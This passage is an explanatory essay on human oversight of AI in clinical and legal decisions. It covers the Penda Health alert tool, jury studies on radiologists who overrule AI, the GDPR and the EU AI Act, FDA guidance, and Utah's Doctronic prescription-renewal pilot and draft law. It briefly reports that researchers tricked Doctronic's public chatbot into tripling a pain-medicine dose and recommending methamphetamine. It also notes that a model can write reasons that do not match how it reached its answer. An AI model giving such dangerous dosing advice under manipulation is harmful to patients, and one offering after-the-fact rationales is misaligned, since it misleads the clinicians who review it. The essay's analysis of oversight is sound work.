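The roles can also be reversed, with the clinician deciding and the model checking for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes such a system at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks what she has written so far. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can open or ignore,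 and a red alert stays on the screen until she has read and acknowledged it.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

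The clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which their work initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. They may have been giving better care, or they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

Getting clinicians to use the tool took a lot of work. In an earlier version, they had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. When there were too many red alerts, clinicians started ignoring them. In the later Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians also did not use much of the model's good advice.

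This arrangement suits people's weaknesses better than asking them to supervise a model that is usually right. The clinician has to think about the patient before she sees any advice, and she loses only the time it takes to dismiss a false alarm. The main danger is that a clinician who knows software will check her prescription may check it less carefully herself. Taib and colleagues measured this problem in mammography, where readers missed cancers that the tool hadn't marked. A green tick on a wrong dose could then do more harm than no tick.

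## Arguments for keeping a person responsible

Defenders of human oversight argue that a model's fault can affect thousands of patients before anyone knows about it, that somebody has to answer for harm, and that people deserve a decision from someone who can hear their side. Without these arguments, the case for oversight would rest only on catching individual errors, and it would weaken with every better model because reviewers miss many errors and change some right answers to wrong ones. The three arguments are separate, and they don't all support having a person approve each output.

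### Faults that nobody expected

The safety argument has two premises. Developers can't list in advance all the ways a model will fail, and when many hospitals use the same model, each fault repeats in all of them. Having a model list the facts before writing a note made the Tortus team's notes much worse, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. A supplier could send a change like that to 500 clinics overnight.

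Suppose 500 doctors see 10,000 patients, and each doctor is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The total will nearly always be between 170 and 230 errors. Now suppose one model handles all 10,000 patients. There is a one in ten chance that an update has introduced a fault, which would cause errors for a fifth of patients. Otherwise the model makes no errors. The average is still 200 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 2,000. A health service that can handle 200 scattered mistakes may be unable to help 2,000 people who need urgent appointments at once.

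One objection is that reviewers who miss most errors offer little protection. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites studies in which probation officers overrode a program's estimates of who would reoffend and made the predictions less accurate. Huq also points out that engineers can correct a machine's bias centrally, which is much easier than fixing the biases of individual officials.

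Repetition partly makes up for weak reviewers, though. If a fault affects 50 letters and each doctor who reads one has only a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-0.1)^{50}\approx 0.005$$

On average, nine patients would get a faulty letter before the first doctor noticed. Noticing the fault protects later patients only if the doctor reports it as well as correcting her own letter, and if someone collects the reports and can switch the model off. Review also fails for mistakes that doctors tend to make too, and for omissions that nobody can detect from the letter, because each reviewer's chance of noticing these is close to zero. The safety argument therefore supports audits, fault reporting and a way to stop the system more strongly than it supports a signature on every letter.

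### Someone to answer for harm

When a wrong dose kills a patient, her family should get an explanation, usually compensation, and some assurance that it won't happen again. A model can't pay damages or lose a licence. According to the accountability argument, a person must therefore answer for what the model does.

That conclusion goes slightly too far, because a hospital or a software company can also explain and pay. Car makers are responsible for faulty brakes even though no professional signs off each journey. A named doctor or solicitor adds knowledge of the particular case and a personal reason to be careful, though that reason isn't always enough. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Charlotin, who tracks false citations, had recently received ten cases from ten different courts in one day, after three years of well-publicised fines.

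A more serious problem is that the person held responsible may not have been able to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started it, and engineers had designed a control room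 that misled the operators.

Elish's other examples include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. According to the police, she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, and Uber had made that her job.

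The doctor with forty letters to sign in ten minutes is in a similar position. Her hospital chose the model and the workload, but her name is on the letters. Defenders of accountability can accept this and keep their argument, because Elish objects to blame without control. The remedy is to give the doctor enough time and authority to review the letters, or to put the liability on whoever denied her these. Utah's draft law on clinical AI, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), would take the second approach for systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the output.

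*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) raises a broader objection. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. He argues that such policies do more harm than good, because they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and then let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. Huq discusses a ruling that fits this pattern. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges could consider a computer's risk score but could not make it the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. This condition did not make the score more accurate.

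Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they plan. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slow, and most hospitals would find it a heavy burden for a tool that drafts appointment letters. For tools that affect who gets treatment or benefits, it seems reasonable to expect the buyer to have tested whether reviewers catch errors. However, Green's evidence doesn't show that weak oversight is always worse than none. That depends on whether the agency would have bought the software without any oversight.

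### Jurors and the radiologist who overrules an AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how jurors might assign blame in malpractice cases. In their study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented cases. In one case, read by 652 people, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in their information about AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Nonalgorithmic gives some of the exact figures.

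| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with the share of its all-clears that are wrong | about a third |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. With about 130 people per version, the gap between 56.3% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the jump to 72.9% is unlikely to be. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why they became more lenient once they knew its error rates.

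The team's 2026 study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain bleed again, but this time the AI always detected it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When he read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The study can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

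The jurors' distinction is defensible, even though the patient in the story suffered the same brain damage with or without the second reading. Negligence law judges a doctor's conduct as well as the result, and a doctor who first makes her own assessment has been more careful.

The effect on radiologists is more worrying, because their position in court is much worse if they wrongly overrule an AI than if no AI had been there. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, describes the result as a set of incentives "not to disagree with AI". Patients then face extra scans and worry. A reviewer who always agrees also corrects nothing, so a legal system that punishes reviewers mainly for disagreeing could leave hospitals with very little oversight, even where people sign off on the AI's findings.

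These participants read short descriptions alone, whereas a real jury hears from experts and debates the case. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. But hospitals and insurers have to guess what a jury would do, so even an exaggerated fear of disagreeing with AI could affect how radiologists work.

### A decision from someone who can hear you

According to the legitimacy argument, a person with power over you should listen to your side and give you reasons, even if that doesn't make the decision more accurate. If a model can't really do either, a person has to decide. The argument is most persuasive when applied to courts and government offices, because people can't go elsewhere if they don't like the decision.

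Huq considers the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects each one. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq thinks the story is misleading, though it is hard to read without wanting such a right.

He doubts that accuracy can support the right, because machines generally make fewer errors than people on the predictions both can make. He thinks dignity could favor either human or machine decisions. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to explain her life to a hurried official who dislikes her than to fill in a form that software will judge. Human institutions also don't always give reasons that people can understand. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as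 an algorithm, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explaining why.

Huq argues that if everyone whom the software turns down can appeal to a person, people with bad cases will appeal along with people with good ones, like Catherine Taylor, and those with more money or education may well appeal more often. The official will sometimes believe people with bad cases and give them money that should have gone to someone else, whose loss will go unreported. Huq also notes that judges gained discretion in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and that the differences between their sentences then grew sharply, in some places almost doubling.

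Huq concludes that people would do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that has sound data and meets proper standards. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, supports him in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi object to this kind of reasoning. They accept that people decide badly but argue that decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of human and machine flaws leaves out.

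Huq's case is strong for the high-volume predictions he had in mind, such as who will miss a court date, where there is plenty of past data. But he excludes decisions with an ethical element and many of the matters that go to trial. An eviction hearing may depend on whether it would be reasonable to put the tenant out of her home, so his article gives a court little reason to replace the judge.

He was also writing about software that turned a fixed set of facts into a score. Taylor could not have told that software it had the wrong woman, but she could tell a current language model, which could prompt her for her date of birth, check the record again and explain the result. This removes much of the practical case for a human listener. However, written reasons now take so little effort to produce that they are weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the case. A model can write reasons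 to suit a result it has already reached, as GPT-4o did in Posner and Saran's experiment. Judges also rationalise, but a litigant can appeal against a judge's reasons on the assumption that they contributed to the outcome.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how a person can sign a decision without having worked out the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the documents, then drafts a ruling with its own analysis of whether to approve the claim. A human referee signs the ruling if he agrees with it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, the referee can check that the ruling makes sense, but he can hardly reread a long transcript to see whether the ruling left out the claimant's best point. If he decided first and then had the model write up his reasons,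 he would make the decision himself, though he would save less time.

### When the person is less accurate

All three arguments face the objection that requiring a person to decide will cause deaths if the person makes worse decisions than the model. Suppose doctors make the wrong choice in 5% of 100,000 urgent decisions and a model would do so in 2%. If one wrong choice in a hundred is fatal, 50 patients die with doctors deciding and 20 with the model. Having someone to sue is a very weak justification for 30 extra deaths, and most patients would presumably value survival more than a hearing.

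A person can be responsible for a decision without making it. Machines in hospital laboratories have counted blood cells for decades. Staff check the samples that the machine flags, and a named director is responsible for its calibration and for withdrawing it if it becomes inaccurate. Technicians aren't expected to recount every sample by hand. This arrangement satisfies the accountability argument because the director has real control, and it also satisfies most of the safety argument. If a model made 60% fewer fatal mistakes, a hospital could reasonably treat the model's part of the decision in the same way.

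Before putting a model in charge, a hospital would need evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do with the hospital's own patients. Good scores on written cases don't establish this, and in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, better decisions on paper didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. An average error rate from a year without a major fault is also little help in estimating the harm from a rare fault that affects a fifth of patients. These are reasons to demand good trials and keep a way of stopping the model, but not to keep the doctor in charge forever. A hospital that has evidence that the model is safer and ignores it should have to explain the resulting deaths.

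The comparison with blood counts works less well when a decision depends on the patient's values. A cell count is right or wrong, but whether to have a colonoscopy is the tired 61-year-old's choice, however accurate the model or doctor is.

### When there is no professional to ask

Many people who use a language model for legal help don't have the option of a solicitor. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants without a lawyer. A rule that allowed models to give legal advice only with a lawyer's approval would leave most of these people with no advice.

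People without lawyers are already using the models. In November 2026 Stanford researchers published a study of complaints in four US state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that almost none of the 2022 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County showed signs of AI writing, while over a third of the 2026 complaints did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that San Francisco's share was also above a third, excluding debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the rise was steepest among people representing themselves.

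These figures depend heavily on the method. Software for detecting AI text is unreliable on legal writing because legal writing is so repetitive. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints depending on its settings. The researchers instead took filings that must have involved AI, because judges had caught invented cases in them, and estimated what share of new complaints looked more like those filings than like ones written before ChatGPT. This is much better than trusting a detector's default settings, but it probably misses people who rewrote the model's text in their own words, so the true share may be higher.

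The share of federal civil cases filed without a lawyer has also risen. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy's *Pro Se Automation*, which covers about 4.6 million cases, found that it had long been around 11% and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If lawyers filed as many cases as before, that means over 60% more cases from people without one. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,600 court documents, the share a detector flagged as containing AI text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text almost completely. These errors could make the measured share too high or too low, but they are unlikely to explain such a large rise in three years.

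More lawsuits don't necessarily mean more justice, because some will be hopeless and take up time that judges could spend on better cases. But *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted filings easier to rule on. Clear writing helps a judge reject a weak claim quickly, and it may help a good one win. None of these studies measured how often people with AI help won, which is what matters most to a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer.

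The main reply to the access objection is that relying on models for access could create two classes of justice. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a world in which the well-off get human representation and everyone else gets an automated substitute. The tenant's landlord can pay a solicitor who uses the same model and also checks what it writes. A government could also cite the tenant's chatbot as a reason to cut legal aid. These concerns support funding lawyers, but they are weak grounds for taking the model away from a tenant who has no lawyer now.

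The tenant is also in a moral crumple zone. She signs the document and is responsible for any invented case in it, although she is least able to check what a real case stands for. Free citation checkers and court help desks would reduce that risk. A person could also be available for the steps hardest to undo, such as signing a settlement that gives up her home. At the hearing, a judge can still listen to her and reject a bad argument from either side.

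### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

European law reflects these arguments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is closest to the legitimacy argument. Since May 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

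Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can claim that it doesn't apply if a clerk glances at each decision and clicks "approve". Green describes this as a loophole for rubber-stamping. Regulators have said that token involvement doesn't count, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, a hospital that nearly always followed a model's referral score might not escape Article 22 by adding a doctor's signature.

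Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement, provided that people can challenge them and have a person review them. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, including health records.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to the safety argument. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that help judges research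 and apply the law or sort emergency patients by urgency, but generally not a chatbot that a solicitor uses to draft a letter.

None of this binds anyone yet, because the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't set a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. An overseer could be well trained and have a clear override button, yet almost never press it when she should.

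### Developers' own policies

The usage policies of the companies that make the models also require human oversight. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bars automating high-stakes decisions in law, medicine and several other fields without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires customers whose products give legal or health advice to consumers to have a qualified professional review the output before it is final, and to disclose the use of AI. Google prohibits automated decisions that harm people's rights in such fields without human supervision.

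Some news outlets reported OpenAI's wording as a ban on medical and legal advice from ChatGPT. The company replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. The policy seems aimed at businesses that give advice to others, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction can still get a detailed answer with no lawyer involved. That is good for access to advice, but the professional review in these policies therefore mostly protects people who are already dealing with a business that has professionals.

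The policies also make the customer responsible for oversight. A clinic that builds a service on one of these models and skips the review has broken its contract, and the developer can cite the policy if a patient is harmed. But the developer knows more than any clinic about how the model fails, and only the developer can fix the fault for everyone.

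## Medical guidance on assistance and clinical decisions

A developer can require "human review" in a usage policy without defining it, but medical regulators have to be more specific because they decide which software needs their approval and what a doctor must do before relying on it. Their requirements differ considerably, and the most detailed come from Utah, where an AI system has been assessing requests for prescription renewals since early 2026.

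### Whether a doctor can check the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
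- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose software reads the tired 61-year-old's record and recommends an urgent referral. If it shows his GP the weight loss, the blood results and the guideline it applied, she can check them, and the software may be exempt. If it gives her only a risk score from an unexplained method, it is probably a device. Software for emergencies tends to fail the fourth condition because a doctor treating a possible stroke has no time for such checks.

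The FDA's previous guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives this change some support, because a ranked list of five diagnoses made doctors worse at rejecting a wrong first answer.

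Language models fit the fourth condition awkwardly. A model can write a persuasive basis for almost any recommendation, and that basis may not match how it reached the answer. The GP can check that the weight loss is in the record and that the guideline exists, but she can't see which facts the model ignored. The condition also requires only that the software make it possible for a doctor to review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't depend on whether she does so, even if she has just 15 seconds for each one.

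### When summarising makes software a device

NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. Under this guidance, a product that only turns speech into text is unlikely to be a medical device, because a doctor can easily verify the text, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The supplier then has to register it with the UK's device regulator in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class.

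NHS England seems right to treat scribes that summarise as medical devices and to exclude those that only transcribe, since summarising requires judgement about what to leave out. But being classed as a device has only mild consequences. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance, so no outside body has to measure how often a scribe omits something important. The main protection is still the doctor who reads the note before approving it. In the United States, companies generally sell much the same scribes without FDA clearance, so a product regulated as a medical device in England could be sold there as ordinary office software.

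### Sorting tools by their users

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. The guidance covers their use in clinical care, patients' own enquiries, clerical work, the training of doctors and nurses, and research. Much of the advice is for governments. The WHO wants them to put a regulator in charge of assessing these models and to require independent audits after release. This is sensible, but many member states don't have regulators with the staff to do it.

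In October 2025, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published guidance on using language models in cancer care, with three tiers based on who uses the model. The first tier covers tools for patients, such as chatbots that answer questions about symptoms. ESMO wants these to supplement care under supervision. The second covers tools for oncologists, which need formal validation and a clinician who remains accountable. The third covers systems that run in the background, for example to extract data from records or match patients to clinical trials.

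The first tier makes sense because a patient is much less able than an oncologist to recognise bad advice. The third covers a risk that is easy to overlook, because if trial-matching software never puts a patient forward, her oncologist has no output to review. ESMO therefore wants hospitals to test these systems continuously and clinicians to know that they are running. But the tiers don't specify how much a tool may decide, since the second can include both a tool that tidies an oncologist's letter and one that recommends stopping chemotherapy.

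### Decisions that the law reserves for clinicians

Some US states have more directly barred software from making certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers can still use AI to process requests, and the restriction doesn't stop software from approving them. Treating denials more strictly than approvals is reasonable because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe human oversight of insurers' adverse decisions as a main theme of this year's state laws.

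Illinois passed a similar restriction for psychotherapy in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates.

These laws can fail in the same way as Article 22 of the GDPR if the clinician only signs off on the software's decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A law that only requires a doctor to make the denial doesn't clearly rule out denials made this quickly.

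*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that hospitals should expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two, and that companies may decide small states aren't worth the trouble.

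### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic is a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. A woman who has used up the refills for her blood pressure tablets needs a prescriber to authorise more, and in much of rural Utah she may struggle to see one. The agreement is a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives some of its rules for a limited time to test a product.

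Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves 30, 60 or 90 days of the same medicine; otherwise it passes her to a physician.

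The original list had 192 medicines, ranging from vitamin D to blood thinners. It contained no controlled substances and no methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken once a week. The AI can't change a dose or start a new medicine, and patients can renew only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician. Physician oversight was to loosen in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
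|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Starting with full review is sensible, but 250 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 contained a dangerous error, the chance that 250 renewals would include none is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{250}\approx 0.61$$

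By the end of Phase Two, after 1,250 patients, it would be about 8%. The state has since tightened the first threshold. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to Phase Two. This makes it harder for good results with antihistamines to hide bad ones with heart drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

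### Whether a renewal is a clinical decision

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Otherwise, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

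The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for Phase One, but it doesn't address what happens when that review ends. The officials also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board (2026) unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting in May.

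Doctronic's own proposal supports the board's main point. In it, Doctronic describes renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks" but promises an assessment that mirrors "the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". If that assessment is necessary, renewal isn't purely administrative. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise told the state that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed or blood tests are overdue.

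Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. A system that asks every patient about side effects may well be more careful than a GP who clicks "renew" in ten seconds. But the GP may know something the patient doesn't mention. Spironolactone, a heart drug on Doctronic's list, can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A patient might truthfully tell the system that she has had her blood test without knowing that it showed high potassium. Unless the system has access to the result, it could approve a medicine that a doctor would stop.

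Security was also disputed. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers tricked Doctronic's technology into tripling a dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, and Utah's version has separate safeguards. The state concluded in its review that harm to ordinary users was unlikely. A patient who lies to get more of a drug poses a different risk, but excluding controlled substances reduces it.

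The FDA could have objected too, since the exemption for decision support covers advice to professionals, but this system deals directly with patients. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

### What agreement with doctors can show

About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Later slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that physicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and that its mistakes tended towards caution.

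Agreement is a weak measure when most requests deserve approval. If physicians would approve 95 of every 100 renewals, software that approved all 100 would match their decisions 95% of the time, yet it would approve all five renewals it should have stopped. The state seems aware of this, since it has someone grade the risk in each disagreement. The early grades ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". The reviewing physicians also judge a recommendation the AI has already made, so automation bias could raise their rate of agreement. A fairer test would have some of them assess the same patients without seeing the AI's answer.

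Tanner reports that the pilot was still in Phase One in November 2026, so it has so far tested software that prepares renewals for doctors to approve. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement that most worried the board.

The office cites the physician's name on every renewal as proof that an accountable practitioner is behind each order, but the original agreement weakens that claim. In it, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a physician for relying on the AI if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but from Phase Two onwards, the named physician could be someone who hadn't looked at the case before the pharmacy received the renewal and wouldn't risk her licence over it.

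### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses a new problem and recommends a new medicine. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, although doctors still have to review every case.

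Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and gels for mild or moderate acne, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription, which takes more medical time than an ordinary appointment. Nolla can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops", the conditions that require it to hand over to a person. An agreement rate alone might not rule out software that approved everyone, but the second requirement would, because that software would approve pregnant patients. In the last stage, physicians would audit at least 10% of cases each month.

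Acne is a good place to start because most mistakes with an acne cream do little damage, and the office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Good results with acne would be weak evidence about blood thinners. Still, Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, and the state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

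### Utah's draft law

Utah's working group on AI in medicine had listed the distinction between autonomous and assistive AI as a gap in the rules, according to the slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*. On 24 November 2026, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and state representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language to fill that gap, for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic describes three classes, based on what a system does before a clinician decides.

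An assistive system can draft a note or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved written protocol and carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it. The draft's last class, "integrated autonomous", covers systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement with the state.

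For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider has to assess "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives anything, and has to be free to alter or refuse it. Five practices don't count:

- reviewing only a sample of the outputs
- reviewing an output after it has reached the patient
- confirming only that the system ran or that someone filled in the form
- letting an output take effect unless a clinician stops it
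- giving the review to a clinician whose workload, schedule or lack of information keeps her from judging each output properly

Of the three forms of oversight, only approval before each output takes effect can qualify a system as assistive. Audits and supervision are still allowed. If a fault caused errors in 50 prescription renewals, a random 5% audit would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. But the audit wouldn't help the other patients who had already taken the wrong medicine, and the hospital couldn't use it to claim that the system was assistive.

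The last exclusion is the most valuable because it covers a doctor who has forty letters to sign in ten minutes. The other rules would mostly let her hospital count her signature as review. However, the draft doesn't specify a number of letters or minutes, so someone will have to decide what workload is too much. The draft also defines review by its conditions rather than its results. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians had training, authority and over twelve minutes per case, but planted errors still misled many of them.

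Hospitals would also have to keep a written record of basic facts about each tool, including which version is running, which patients it is for and who can overrule it. This could become harder from 28 December, when a federal rule will stop requiring certified record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Utah's hospitals would then have to get that information from the vendors.

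### Who pays when the output is wrong

Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself be negligent. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, she would be presumed to have met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the system's developer or the hospital that chose and configured the system.

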